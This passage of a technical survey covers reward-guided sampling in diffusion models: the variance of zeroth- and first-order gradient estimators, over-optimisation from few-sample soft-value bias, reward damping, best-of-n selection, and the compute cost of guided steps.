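The zeroth-order estimator needs about $d$ draws for its typical error to be no larger than the gradient. Stable Diffusion 1.5 represents a 512 × 512 image as a latent with 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so $d$ = 16,384. With 16 draws, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients would be only about 0.03.

Steering with 16 candidates per step can still work because the sampler does not need an accurate gradient at every step. Most of the error is perpendicular to the true gradient and changes randomly from step to step, so it acts mainly as extra sampling noise, while the estimate's small component along the gradient accumulates.

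We can calculate how much extra noise it adds. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the reward over the continuations from one state. After centring, a zeroth-order estimate shifts the next state by $\frac{\sigma}{\alpha K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)\,\varepsilon_k$, which has a random error of about $\sigma S/(\alpha\sqrt{K})$ in each coordinate. The sampler's own noise is $\sigma$, so the ratio of the two is

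$$\frac{S}{\alpha\sqrt{K}}$$

If the temperature $\alpha$ equals $S$ and $K = 16$, the extra noise is a quarter as large as the sampler's own noise and raises the total variance by about 6%. If $\alpha$ is ten times smaller, the extra noise is 2.5 times as large as the sampler's own, which would probably ruin the image unless the sampler rescaled the combined noise. Halving $\alpha$ requires four times as many draws to keep the same ratio.

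### Why the estimate gets noisier late in sampling

The calculation for a linear reward assumed that all the randomness came from one step. In a full rollout, every later step adds noise too, and this changes the reward in ways that have nothing to do with the current step. Suppose that the current step's noise accounts for a fraction $f$ of the variance in the final reward. For a linear reward with Gaussian noise, the variance of the centred estimator divided by the squared length of the gradient becomes

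$$\frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{d}{f} + 1\Big)$$

If 50 remaining steps contribute equally, $f$ is 0.02, and the estimator needs about 50 times as many draws as before.

The covariance formula for the hard value avoids this penalty by multiplying the reward by the finished sample's whole deviation from the denoised estimate, instead of by the noise of one step. It may also reduce the effect of dimension, since the required number of samples depends on $k$ rather than $d$ if the posterior is Gaussian and varies in only $k$ directions. But the formula needs samples from the true posterior and an accurate denoised estimate.

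Lee and colleagues derive how the variance of the usual zeroth-order lookahead estimator depends on the sampler. Given the current state and $K$ independent continuations, they write

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\hat\Psi^{\text{LA},0} \mid x_t\big) = \frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\Big)^2 \mathrm{Cov}\big(r(x_0)\,\varepsilon \mid x_t\big) \approx \frac{1}{K}\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\alpha\,\Omega}\Big)^2$$

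The approximation sets the variance of $r(x_0)\,\varepsilon$ in each coordinate to 1. This is reasonable for the policy-gradient experiments, which replace the raw reward with one normalised within a group of samples.

The factor $\sigma/\Omega$ explains the trend. A common stochastic sampler for flow models uses $\sigma^2 = c^2 \frac{t}{1-t}\Delta t$, where the constant $c$ sets the amount of noise. Substituting this into the formula for $\Omega$ gives

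$$\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\Omega}\Big)^2 = \frac{c^2}{(1 + c^2/2)^2} \cdot \frac{1-t}{t\,\Delta t}$$

The variance is therefore 81 times as large at $t = 0.1$ as at $t = 0.9$. Doubling the number of steps also doubles the variance, because each step then adds less noise. The estimator computes the effect of this small perturbation from the final reward and divides by the perturbation's size.

This trend affects fine-tuning more directly than steering. Fine-tuning trains the network toward a guided score, so the variance of that score matters. A steered sampler multiplies the guidance by $\Omega$, which cancels the $\Omega$ in the denominator. Relative to the sampler's noise, the error is $S/(\alpha\sqrt{K})$ at every noise level. If the sampler subtracts the mean reward of continuations from the same state, $S$ also tends to shrink as the outcome becomes settled. Late errors can still harm the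 sample because few steps remain to correct them.

### Reducing the variance

Subtracting the mean reward takes almost no extra compute, since the sampler has already computed the rewards. If the mean comes from the same $K$ draws, the expected value of the estimate shrinks by a factor of $(K-1)/K$ but keeps its direction. Dividing by $K - 1$ instead of $K$ corrects this. Some methods also divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, which effectively sets a different temperature at each state and so changes the target.

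Branching more widely reduces the variance in proportion to $1/K$ without changing the target, but the compute cost grows in proportion to $K$.

Another option is to keep only some steps random. TempFlow-GRPO, for example, adds noise at one step and then finishes each branch with a deterministic sampler. Differences between the final rewards then come only from that noise, so $f$ rises to 1. But the estimator now estimates the reward of a deterministic continuation instead of averaging over all possible continuations from the current state. Lee and colleagues point out that this changes the underlying control problem as well as the variance.

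A shallower lookahead also removes the noise of the later steps, because it scores a denoised estimate instead of a finished sample. This estimate averages over the remaining uncertainty before the reward is computed. Scoring it lowers the variance and uses less compute, but introduces the Jensen gap when the reward is nonlinear.

The two-point example shows what these changes do to the total error. Take the step from $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.45$ at $x_t = 0$, with reward $x^3$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.1$. The correct average gradient of the hard value at the next state is 1.79. The last two columns give the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance:

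| Estimator | Mean | Variance of one draw | Error with 4 draws | Error with 64 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of random full rollouts | 1.79 | 6.78 | 1.30 | 0.33 |
| Scores of deterministic full rollouts | 2.52 | 3.63 | 1.20 | 0.77 |
| Scores of denoised estimates one step ahead | 1.14 | 3.03 | 1.09 | 0.68 |
| Gradients at denoised estimates one step ahead | 1.14 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The only unbiased estimator has the largest error with four draws. At nine draws, its error falls below that of scores taken one step ahead, and at 15, below that of gradients taken one step ahead. With 64 draws, it has the smallest error.

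Those comparisons favour full rollouts because they ignore compute. From $t = 0.45$ with steps of 0.05, a full rollout needs nine network evaluations, while a denoised estimate needs one. With equal compute, scores one step ahead would have a lower error than random full rollouts up to a budget of about 138 evaluations, or 15 full rollouts.

### A two-dimensional test with a known answer

Lee and colleagues tested the same trade-off in two dimensions. Their data distribution was an equal mixture of three Gaussians with unit variance, centred at $(3, -\sqrt{3})$, $(-3, -\sqrt{3})$ and $(0, 2\sqrt{3})$. The reward was $r(x) = x_1/2 + 3$, where $x_1$ is the horizontal coordinate, and the temperature was 1.

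With a linear reward, the tilted distribution is still a mixture of Gaussians. Each centre moves 0.5 to the right, and the probabilities of the right, left and top clusters become about 79%, 4% and 17%. The score is therefore known exactly at every noise level, with and without the tilt. The difference between the two scores is the ideal value guidance, which served as the correct answer.

Lee and colleagues trained small diffusion models on the original and tilted distributions and sampled with random noise at every 10th step of a 500-step schedule. They then measured each estimator's root-mean-square error against the number of network evaluations.

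First-order estimates with a one-step lookahead were severely biased at high noise, so extra samples could not bring them close to the correct gradient. Full-rollout zeroth-order estimates were unbiased but needed many more samples. Subtracting the mean reward substantially reduced their error without extra compute.

When samples were limited, a shallower lookahead could be more accurate than a full rollout and use less compute, especially for zeroth-order estimators, because the denoised estimate averages out much of the remaining randomness. At a given lookahead depth, first-order estimates usually improved faster than zeroth-order estimates as samples were added. The first-order estimators in this comparison differentiated through the whole chain of denoising steps, which is feasible for a tiny network but very demanding for an image model.

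Lee and colleagues also varied the branching while keeping the number of samples fixed, splitting some branches once into many continuations and others repeatedly into a few. The errors were similar, so using several continuations mattered more than how they were arranged. Keeping only some steps random also reduced the error, although part of that improvement came from making the value easier to predict.

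The test probably understates the variance problem for images, because the factor $d + 1$ is only 3 when $d = 2$, compared with many thousands for an image latent. But the linear reward also removes the Jensen gap, the main weakness of a shallow lookahead. We therefore can't use the test to choose a lookahead depth for a real image reward.

The bias at high noise is also hard to interpret. If both estimators used the same model, one-step gradients and full-rollout scores should have the same mean for a linear reward. The gap between the hard and soft values would affect both equally, so the difference in bias must come from something else, such as continuations from different models. The experiment is stronger evidence about variance than about the cause of this bias.

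### When reward gradients are noisier

First-order estimators can have higher variance than zeroth-order ones. On the steep ramp from earlier, with $x = 0.5\varepsilon$, the rare draws with a gradient of 100 give the first-order estimator a variance of 79. The zeroth-order estimator has a variance of about 1.4, or 0.36 after subtracting the mean reward. A ramp ten times narrower would increase the first-order variance about tenfold but hardly change the zeroth-order variance.

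Suh and colleagues explain this difference with a bound on the zeroth-order variance. For a single Gaussian step in $d$ dimensions and a reward between $-B$ and $B$, it reduces to

$$\text{total variance} \le \frac{B^2 d}{K\sigma^2}$$

The bound on the zeroth-order estimate's variance depends on the size of the reward but not on its gradient. The first-order estimate's variance depends on how much the gradient varies, so it can be arbitrarily large even when the reward is bounded.

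The problem appears in a simulation where one block pushes another toward a goal and contact between them is modelled as a spring. With a soft spring of stiffness 10, optimisation with gradients worked better. With a stiffness of 1,000, a small change in position caused a large change in force, and optimisation with scores worked better.

A long chain of calculations can also make gradients noisy, even if no single step is steep. Suh and colleagues simulated a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and found that the variance of the first-order estimator grew past that of the zeroth-order one as the simulation ran longer.

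A simplified example shows how the variance can grow with the number of steps. Suppose a gradient starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by 0.5 or 1.5, independently and with equal probability. Its mean stays at 1, but its variance after $H$ steps is $1.25^H - 1$, which is about 8 after 10 steps and 70,000 after 50. Differentiating through a full diffusion rollout involves the same kind of product, although the sampler need not be chaotic.

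Discontinuities cause a different failure, in which gradients that appear precise can lead the optimiser to the wrong solution. In one of Suh and colleagues' examples, a ball strikes a pivoting bar, and the goal is to transfer as much angular momentum as possible. Following the gradient improved the transfer until the ball missed the bar, and the optimiser could not recover. Zeroth-order estimates included nearby throws that missed, so the optimiser settled at a safer point. In another task, a paddle had to bounce balls toward a target. The controller optimised with gradients still missed many balls, while the one optimised with zeroth-order estimates worked from a range of starting positions.

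These examples come from robotics. A smooth neural reward scored one or two denoising steps ahead is much less likely to behave this way. The risk is higher when the reward has a sharp threshold, when the sampler differentiates through many steps, or when a small change in the noisy state can switch the finished sample from one mode to another.

### Combining gradients and scores

If both estimates are available, a sampler can average them with a weight $w$:

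$$\hat g = w\,\hat g_1 + (1-w)\,\hat g_0, \qquad w = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_0}{\mathrm{Var}_0 + \mathrm{Var}_1}$$

Here $\hat g_1$ is the first-order estimate and $\hat g_0$ the zeroth-order one. The weight $w$ minimises the variance of the combined estimate when the two are unbiased and independent. In the example with $r = x^2$, $\hat g_1$ has variance 1 and $\hat g_0$ has variance 10.5, so $w$ is 0.91 and the combined variance is also 0.91. This is only 9% lower than the variance of $\hat g_1$ alone, so the main reason to combine the estimates is to have a fallback when the gradients fail.

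For the fallback to work, the sampler has to detect the failure. Suh and colleagues limit the first-order weight so that

$$e + w\,\|\hat g_1 - \hat g_0\| \le \gamma$$

where $e$ bounds the likely error of the zeroth-order estimate and $\gamma$ is the largest error the user will accept. When the two estimates disagree strongly, the combined estimate moves toward the zeroth-order one. On the paddle task, the method learned a successful controller slightly faster than scores alone did.

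But the limit is hard to set. When Onoda and colleagues repeated these experiments, they needed values of $\gamma$ from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. With only ten samples, the zeroth-order estimate could be so uncertain that the method ignored useful gradients.

Their own check, mentioned earlier, is easier to set. Leaving out a small allowance for sampling error, it trusts the gradients only if

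$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla r] \ge 2(1-c)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}[r]}{\sigma^2} - 2\,\big\|\overline{\nabla r}\big\|^2$$

where $\overline{\nabla r}$ is the average gradient and $c$ allows the reward to differ from a quadratic function. For $r = x^2$ in the one-step example, both sides equal 1 when $c = 0$. With their usual setting of 0.3, the right-hand side falls to −1.7, so the gradients pass. If a batch misses the steep ramp, every gradient is 0 but the rewards still vary between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of each, the right-hand side is about 1.4, so the gradients fail and the method uses only the scores.

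Onoda and colleagues found that performance hardly changed as $c$ varied between 0.1 and 0.9. In their robot-control tests, inverse-variance weighting did well without this check. Those tests used contacts 10 times stiffer than in earlier work for a four-legged robot and 50 times stiffer for a hopping one. Computing the weights separately for each time step and each component of the action gave the best results on both robots. On the hopping robot, scores alone also beat gradients alone. These methods estimate variances from many parallel simulations, and a steered sampler would need several continuations of each image to do the same.

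Another way to combine the estimators is to use each for a different part of the calculation, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do for fine-tuning in *Half-order Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model*. An earlier version of the paper, *Zeroth-order Informed Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Model* (2025), cites an estimate that full backpropagation through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion 1.4 would need about 1 TB of GPU memory, even for one image. The usual shortcut is to backpropagate through only the last few steps, but in their test with an aesthetic reward this caused the model to collapse, and keeping fewer steps made the collapse worse.

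Their half-order estimator multiplies the final reward by the noise at one step, as a policy gradient does, but also differentiates exactly through a short chain of neighbouring steps. An ordinary policy gradient is the special case in which this chain has length one. The complete optimiser adds three estimates at each update:

1. An exact gradient through the reward model and the last denoising step.
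2. A half-order estimate for a randomly chosen chain of $h$ consecutive steps.
3. A zeroth-order estimate for the remaining steps, obtained by adding noise to the network's weights.

Choosing the chain at random gives every part of the sampling process some of the more precise estimates during training. Ren and colleagues report that the optimiser beat all their baselines on image and video generation. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, first-order estimates have no more variance than zeroth-order ones, but the steep ramp and the double pendulum show that this is not always true.

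The optimiser would need changes before it could steer a sampler. Steering doesn't change the network's weights, so the third estimate has no direct counterpart. The random choice of chain also relies on averaging over many training updates, but a steered sample passes through each noise level only once. A steering method could still use exact gradients for the reward model and the last few steps, and scores for the longer path before them, but we can't infer from the fine-tuning results how well this would work.

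## Over-optimisation and missed modes with few samples

Averaging more draws reduces random error, and scoring clean posterior samples instead of the denoised estimate removes the Jensen gap. A guided sampler can still fail to match the reward-tilted distribution, because the soft value is the logarithm of an average, and estimating it from a few samples gives a biased result. When guidance uses reward gradients, this bias can make the sampler over-optimise the reward, even if the reward is simple and the model is exact. Guidance from a few samples can also miss distant modes with higher rewards.

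### The logarithm of a small sample

Given $K$ posterior samples, the natural estimate of the soft value replaces the expectation with a sample average:

$$\hat{V}_K = \alpha \log \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{r(x_0^{(k)})/\alpha}$$

The sample average inside the logarithm is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average because the logarithm is concave. If the weights $e^{r/\alpha}$ have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the bias of $\hat V_K/\alpha$ is about $-s^2/(2Km^2)$. *Planning under Noise with Neural Operators* (2026) derives this formula for bounded weights and removes most of the bias by estimating this term from the same samples. *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that the same bias occurs in some kinds of reinforcement learning.

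The correction works only when the weights are fairly similar. If $r/\alpha$ is Gaussian over the posterior with a standard deviation of 1, eight samples underestimate $V/\alpha$ by about 0.11. With a standard deviation of 3, the formula gives an absurd error of about 500 because eight samples are far too few for it to apply.

With one sample, the logarithm cancels the exponential and $\hat{V}_1$ is the reward of that sample. Its average is the hard value, so one-sample guidance from reward gradients follows the gradient of the hard value on average. Adding samples gradually moves the estimate's average toward the soft value. According to *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025), most methods based on gradients, particles or search replace the soft value with the average reward, and then replace that average with the reward of the denoised estimate.

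The hard value does not account for the chance of an unusually good outcome, so it underestimates the value of a state most when the possible outcomes vary most in reward. This uneven error distorts guidance, whereas a constant error would not, because guidance uses only the gradient. If the reward falls off quadratically from a peak, the underestimate is largest far from the peak, so the sampler pushes too hard toward the peak.

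### A Gaussian example

Dandapanthula and Boffi calculate how much this matters for Gaussian data with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_0^2$ in every direction. The reward is $r(x) = -\|x - a\|^2$, which peaks at $a$. Steering moves the mean some fraction of the way from $\mu$ to $a$, called the pull, and leaves some fraction of the original variance. Both depend only on $u = \sigma_0^2/\alpha$. Exact tilting gives

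$$\text{pull} = \frac{2u}{1 + 2u}, \qquad \text{remaining variance} = \frac{1}{1 + 2u}$$

One-sample guidance in a deterministic sampler gives

$$\text{pull} = \sqrt{\pi u}\; e^{-u}\, \mathrm{erfi}(\sqrt{u}), \qquad \text{remaining variance} = e^{-2u}$$

where $\mathrm{erfi}(z) = \frac{2}{\sqrt{\pi}} \int_0^z e^{y^2} dy$. These formulas hold in the limit of many small steps, where the random errors of the individual estimates average out, so the difference between the two results is entirely bias.

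| $u = \sigma_0^2/\alpha$ | Exact pull | One-sample pull | Exact remaining variance | One-sample remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 83% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 50% | 37% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.08 | 33% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 20% | 1.8% |

At $u = 1$, exact tilting moves the mean two-thirds of the way to the peak and keeps a third of the variance. One-sample guidance moves the mean past the peak and keeps less than half as much variance as exact tilting does. The loss of variance gets worse at low temperatures because it is exponential in $u$.

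The overshoot depends on the sampler being deterministic. For a stochastic sampler with the memoryless schedule, the same equations give a pull of $1 - e^{-2u}$ (0.86 at $u = 1$) and a remaining variance of $(1 - e^{-4u})/(4u)$ (25% at $u = 1$). The fresh noise restores some of the spread, but the samples are still too concentrated. Flow map reward guidance, which uses one deterministic endpoint, doesn't overshoot either, but the variance of its samples shrinks exponentially.

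The excess is visible in the guidance at a single state. Let $\sigma_{0|t}^2$ be the variance of the posterior and $A$ the Jacobian of the denoised estimate. The ideal guidance is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\nabla V_t = -\frac{2}{\alpha}\, \frac{A\,(\hat{x}_0 - a)}{1 + 2\sigma_{0|t}^2/\alpha}$$

One-sample guidance has the same form without the denominator, so it points in the right direction but is too long. When $\sigma_0^2 = \alpha = 1$, it is three times the correct length at $t = 1$, twice the correct length at $t = 0.5$, and correct at $t = 0$.

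### Why more samples help slowly

Write each posterior sample as $\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{0|t}\,\varepsilon_k$. With $K$ samples, the guidance becomes

$$-\frac{2}{\alpha} A\,\big(\hat{x}_0 - a + \sigma_{0|t} W\big), \qquad W = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, \varepsilon_k$$

where the weights $w_k$ are proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$ and add up to 1. The samples correct the guidance only through $W$, the weighted average of their noises. In any fixed direction, $W$ cannot exceed the largest of the $K$ draws, and that maximum is at most $\sqrt{2\log K}$ on average. This is 2.0 for 8 samples, 2.9 for 64 and 3.7 for 1,000.

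Dandapanthula and Boffi use this fact to bound how far extra samples can move the output. They show that every output of $K$-sample guidance can be paired with an output of one-sample guidance that is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log K}$ away. The constant depends on the temperature and the covariance of the data, but not on the number of dimensions.

We can also work out how many samples a given correction needs. Suppose that reweighting the posterior by $e^{r/\alpha}$ should move its mean by $z$ standard deviations. Then $W$ has to average $z$ in that direction, which requires

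$$K \ge e^{z^2/2}$$

A shift of two standard deviations needs at least 8 samples, and a shift of four needs about 3,000. Small shifts add up across directions, so a tilt that moves each of 100 independent coordinates by 0.4 standard deviations produces a total shift of four. An image posterior probably varies in far fewer independent directions than its latent has numbers, so we can't calculate how many samples images need from the latent's size. But going from one sample to eight could easily make little difference.

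### Damping the reward

In the Gaussian example, the sampler can simply divide by the excess factor. This amounts to replacing the temperature $\alpha$ with

$$\alpha_t = \alpha + 2\sigma_{0|t}^2, \qquad \sigma_{0|t}^2 = \frac{t^2 \sigma_0^2}{t^2 + (1-t)^2 \sigma_0^2}$$

Dandapanthula and Boffi call this reward damping. It weakens guidance at high noise, restores it to full strength by the end of sampling, and needs no extra compute. For Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction and this quadratic reward, it recovers the exact guidance from one sample per step.

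Using one lower strength throughout works less well. At $u = 1$, weakening one-sample guidance until the pull is correct leaves 41% of the variance instead of 33%. Injecting less noise than the memoryless schedule also counteracts the bias, because it weakens the pull and increases the variance, but no practical schedule gives the exact tilt.

The factor of 2 in the formula comes from the curvature of the reward. For a quadratic reward with second derivative $h$, the same calculation gives $\alpha_t = \alpha - h\sigma_{0|t}^2$. A linear reward ($h = 0$) needs no damping, and one-sample guidance is too weak for a reward that curves upward ($h > 0$). Damping has the right sign near a smooth peak, where the reward curves downward, but a neural reward may curve differently in each direction.

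The variance $\sigma_0^2$ has no clear meaning for images, so Dandapanthula and Boffi treat it as a setting to tune. In a two-dimensional test where the reward had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the concentration. Damping also cannot help a sampler find a better mode, since it changes only the length of the guidance.

### Choosing between distant modes

For a mixture of Gaussians, the ideal guidance weights each mode by its probability given the current state and by the average of $e^{r/\alpha}$ within it. A distant mode can therefore attract the sampler strongly if its reward is high enough. A few posterior samples usually all come from the nearest mode, so they carry no information about the others. Even when some come from other modes, their reward gradients mostly point toward higher reward within each sample's own mode.

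Theorem 6 of Dandapanthula and Boffi proves this failure in an extreme case. The data form two equal Gaussian clusters centred at $-m$ and $m$, and the reward is $-R$ for negative samples and 0 for the rest. The probability of ending with a nonnegative sample is then:

| Method | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exact tilting | $1/(1 + e^{-R/\alpha})$ |
| Gradient guidance with any finite number of posterior samples | $1/2$ |
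| Best of $n$ guided samples | $1 - 2^{-n}$ |

Because this is a step reward, every gradient is zero and guidance changes nothing. Best-of-n still works because each new starting noise gives another chance of landing in the right cluster, and the final sample is chosen by its reward, which requires no gradient. In a simulation with clusters at −5 and 5, single samples landed in the right cluster 50% of the time, the best of two 74% and the best of four 93%.

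Best-of-n can select a mode, but it does not sample from the tilted distribution. With two equally likely modes and $R/\alpha = 1$, exact tilting puts 73% of samples in the good mode, while best-of-three puts 87.5% there. The number of samples acts like a temperature setting and can also overshoot. Best-of-n also needs many samples to find rare modes. If the good mode appears in only 1% of samples, it takes 69 samples to have an even chance of finding it.

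A smooth reward provides a gradient for guidance to follow. When the reward was a bump centred at 3, gradient guidance sent more samples to the positive cluster, and best-of-n sent even more.

### Tests on a checkerboard and on FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested both problems on a model trained to sample uniformly from the filled squares of a two-dimensional checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump with a maximum of 1, and the temperature was 0.1. Because rejection sampling can draw from the exact tilt in this case, Dandapanthula and Boffi could measure how closely each method matched it:

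| Method | Mean reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilt | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, 1 posterior sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, 8 posterior samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided samples | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided samples | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone left the reward too low and the samples too spread out, the opposite of over-optimisation, because the failure to choose between squares outweighed the excess concentration within them. Using eight posterior samples helped only a little. Taking the best of four gave the highest reward but much too concentrated a distribution, so mean reward is a poor measure of success when the aim is to match the tilted distribution.

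Damping brought the best of four close to the exact result, but the best of two without damping was nearly as close and used about half the compute. A user who doesn't know the exact result would not know which combination to choose.

The evidence from FLUX.1-dev is mostly visual. With a reward for brightness inside a circle at the top right, undamped guidance removed a welder from the scene, while damped guidance kept the welder. With a reward for blueness, undamped guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept the fur orange and turned the background and the fox's sweater blue. Similar comparisons used ImageReward. Dandapanthula and Boffi generated four images per setting for these tests and report no scores, so their claim that damping works as well as using eight posterior samples is based on visual comparison.

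The FLUX.1 runs also depart from the theory by rescaling the estimated gradient to unit length for numerical stability, even though the Gaussian analysis finds that the error is in its length. Damping then acted only as a schedule for guidance strength. With typical settings of $1/\alpha = 100$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, it lowered the strength to about 34 at $t = 0.5$ and 48 at $t = 0.1$. For four of the six prompts, the weaker undamped runs used a strength of 50, so the benefit of damping could partly come from weaker guidance at high noise.

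Dandapanthula and Boffi did measure one FLUX.1 experiment. The prompt described a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER", and the reward came from a vision-language model asked whether the word "ECLIPSE" was clearly visible. The table gives its average probability of answering yes, based on 20 images per method:

| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
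| Guidance, 1 posterior sample | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, 8 posterior samples | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guidance with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

One-sample guidance lowered the score it was meant to raise. Damping scored higher than no guidance, but the difference was within the margin of error. Choosing the best of 16 brought every method to about 0.9, so nearly all the improvement came from trying different starting noises. The run with eight posterior samples also used half the guidance strength, which may explain some of its advantage over one sample.

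### What changes when guidance uses only scores

Zeroth-order guidance toward the soft value has the same shortage of samples, but its error goes the other way. In the Gaussian example, weighting posterior samples by $e^{r/\alpha}$ gives the guidance

$$\frac{A\,W}{\sigma_{0|t}}$$

with the same $W$ as before. One sample gives no useful guidance, as in the two-point example, while one-sample gradient guidance is too strong. As $K$ grows, both approach the ideal guidance from opposite sides. The requirement $K \ge e^{z^2/2}$ therefore applies to both, but with too few samples, score weighting steers too little.

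Takakura and colleagues' image results fit this pattern. They compared DOIT, which estimates the soft value's gradient from scores, with their unbiased estimate of the hard value's gradient, using four or eight posterior samples. On FLUX.1-dev, with a prompt for a portrait of a golden-yellow lion, ImageReward was 0.05 without guidance, 0.45 with DOIT and 1.66 with the hard-value estimate. They tuned the guidance strength separately for each method, so DOIT's lower score was not caused by a shared strength that suited it poorly.

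However, the hard-value estimate has the same average as one-sample gradient guidance, so it over-concentrates samples by the same amount in the Gaussian example. Averaging more scores does not help, because the average converges to the wrong target. Damping would correct the estimate in this example, as it does for gradient guidance.

The proof that guidance cannot choose between modes depends on differentiating the reward. Scores can detect a step in the reward as long as some posterior samples land on each side. Takakura and colleagues tested this with two clusters at −3 and 3 and a reward of 10 for nonnegative samples. Guidance toward the hard value produced samples in the right cluster but with the wrong distribution. Few-sample guidance toward the soft value sometimes produced samples in the wrong cluster.

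The regularised version pulls samples back toward the pretrained distribution. With guidance strength $w$, it shifts each step by $w\sigma^2(\nabla V_t^{\text{hard}} + \alpha s_t)$ and multiplies the variance of the sampler's noise by $1 + 2w\alpha$. In the two-cluster test, its samples were close to the exact tilted distribution. On images, it gave a better trade-off between blueness and ImageReward than the unregularised version.

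### When exact tilting is intractable

A better estimator cannot always close the gap. The hardness proof in the first section uses the same kind of reward as the Gaussian example, a downward-curving quadratic, and that example is easy only because its data are Gaussian.

An upward-curving quadratic can be much easier. In their February 2026 paper, Moitra and colleagues use the identity

$$e^{\|Lx\|^2/2} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)}\big[e^{z \cdot Lx}\big]$$

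This turns the tilt into a mixture of linear tilts, each with a closed-form score. The sampler draws $z$ with the right probability, then samples from the corresponding linear tilt. The running time grows exponentially with the number of rows of $L$, so the method is practical only if the reward depends on only a few combinations of coordinates. Without that restriction, upward-curving quadratics are provably intractable too.

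In May, Moitra and colleagues extended the method to any convex reward that depends on a few combinations of coordinates. They bound the reward from above with a smooth combination of tangent planes, sample from the resulting mixture of linear tilts, and reject some samples to correct for the difference. If the reward divided by $\alpha$ has a slope of at most 1 over a region of radius 10, they need at most 41 planes in one dimension and 68,921 in three.

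Downward-curving rewards become tractable if we measure closeness to the pretrained model by Wasserstein distance instead of KL, but this changes the target distribution, as in the earlier example with two clusters. All these guarantees assume exact scores. Preference models generally have neither the required curvature nor such a simple dependence on the image, so the positive results don't apply to them.

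### A flawed reward or a flawed estimate

Earlier work mostly attributed over-optimisation to the complexity of neural rewards or to biases from training the generator. The Gaussian example has neither problem, since its reward and scores are exact, but one-sample guidance still over-concentrates. Estimator error alone can therefore cause over-optimisation. A flawed reward can also cause it, as with the bird classifier that accepted images without birds.

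The two causes need different remedies. If the exact tilt favours bad images, a more accurate estimator will only bring the sampler closer to them, and the user needs a better reward or a higher temperature. If the exact tilt favours good images but the guided samples are still bad, then damping, more posterior samples or best-of-n may help.

One way to check how much of the damage came from the estimator is to generate many unguided samples and resample them in proportion to $e^{r/\alpha}$. This approximates the exact tilt without guidance, although at low temperatures a single sample may get nearly all the weight. Nobody has made this comparison for the FLUX.1 pictures, and the pictures alone aren't enough to tell, because a plain blue image satisfies the blueness reward.

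Accurate values do guarantee a good match if the sampler uses them correctly. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) considers a sampler that draws each step exactly from the distribution implied by its estimated soft values. If $r/\alpha$ is at most $B$ in size, the total variation distance from the exact tilt, which is the largest difference in probability for any event, is at most

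$$\frac{e^{2B}}{2} \sqrt{\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{v}_t - v_t)^2\big]}$$

where $v_t = V_t/\alpha$, $\hat{v}_t$ is its estimate, and the averages are over the pretrained model's noisy states. At $B = 5$, the factor in front is already about 11,000, so at low temperatures the bound is useful only if the value estimates are extremely accurate.

Even an exact tilt toward a good reward can produce some very bad samples, because it trades off average reward against KL. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a molecule generator that produces stable candidates on average but occasionally a highly unstable one. The paper's method changes the target to account for these rare failures by adding a penalty based on how bad the worst outcomes are on average.

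## Compute cost and where to spend it

Damping takes no extra compute, but most other improvements to an estimate do. Looking further ahead, averaging more continuations and backpropagating through the generator all make each image slower to generate. A user could use the same compute to generate several unguided images and keep the one with the highest reward, so guidance is worthwhile only if it does better than that.

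### The cost of one guided step

An unguided step runs the generator forward once. The table gives the total compute for one step under each kind of guidance. $K$ is the branching width, and $m$ is the number of further generator passes each continuation takes before the sampler scores it.

| Guidance | Generator forward | Generator backward | Other networks | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
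| None | 1 | 0 | None | None |
| Shallow first-order | 1 | 1 | Decoder and reward, forward and backward | Layer outputs of all three networks |
| Deep first-order | $1 + m$ | $1 + m$ | Decoder and reward, forward and backward | The same, with $1 + m$ sets for the generator |
| Learned value | 1 | 0 | Value model, forward and backward | Layer outputs of the value model |
| Zeroth-order | $1 + Km$ | 0 | Decoder and reward, $K$ times forward | Little, if candidates run one at a time |

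For zeroth-order guidance, $m = 1$ means scoring the denoised estimate one step ahead.

Backward passes take memory as well as time, because they need layer outputs that a forward pass alone could discard. If a deep first-order method recomputes these outputs instead of storing them, it needs another $1 + m$ forward passes. Classifier-free guidance can double every generator entry in the table, because it runs the network both with and without the prompt.

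### A worked budget

This example uses a 50-step sampler and measures compute in forward passes through the generator. It assumes that a forward pass takes 0.5 units for the decoder, 0.1 for the reward model and 0.25 for a learned value model, and that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass through the same network. These figures are only illustrative. The factor of two is a common rule of thumb from training.

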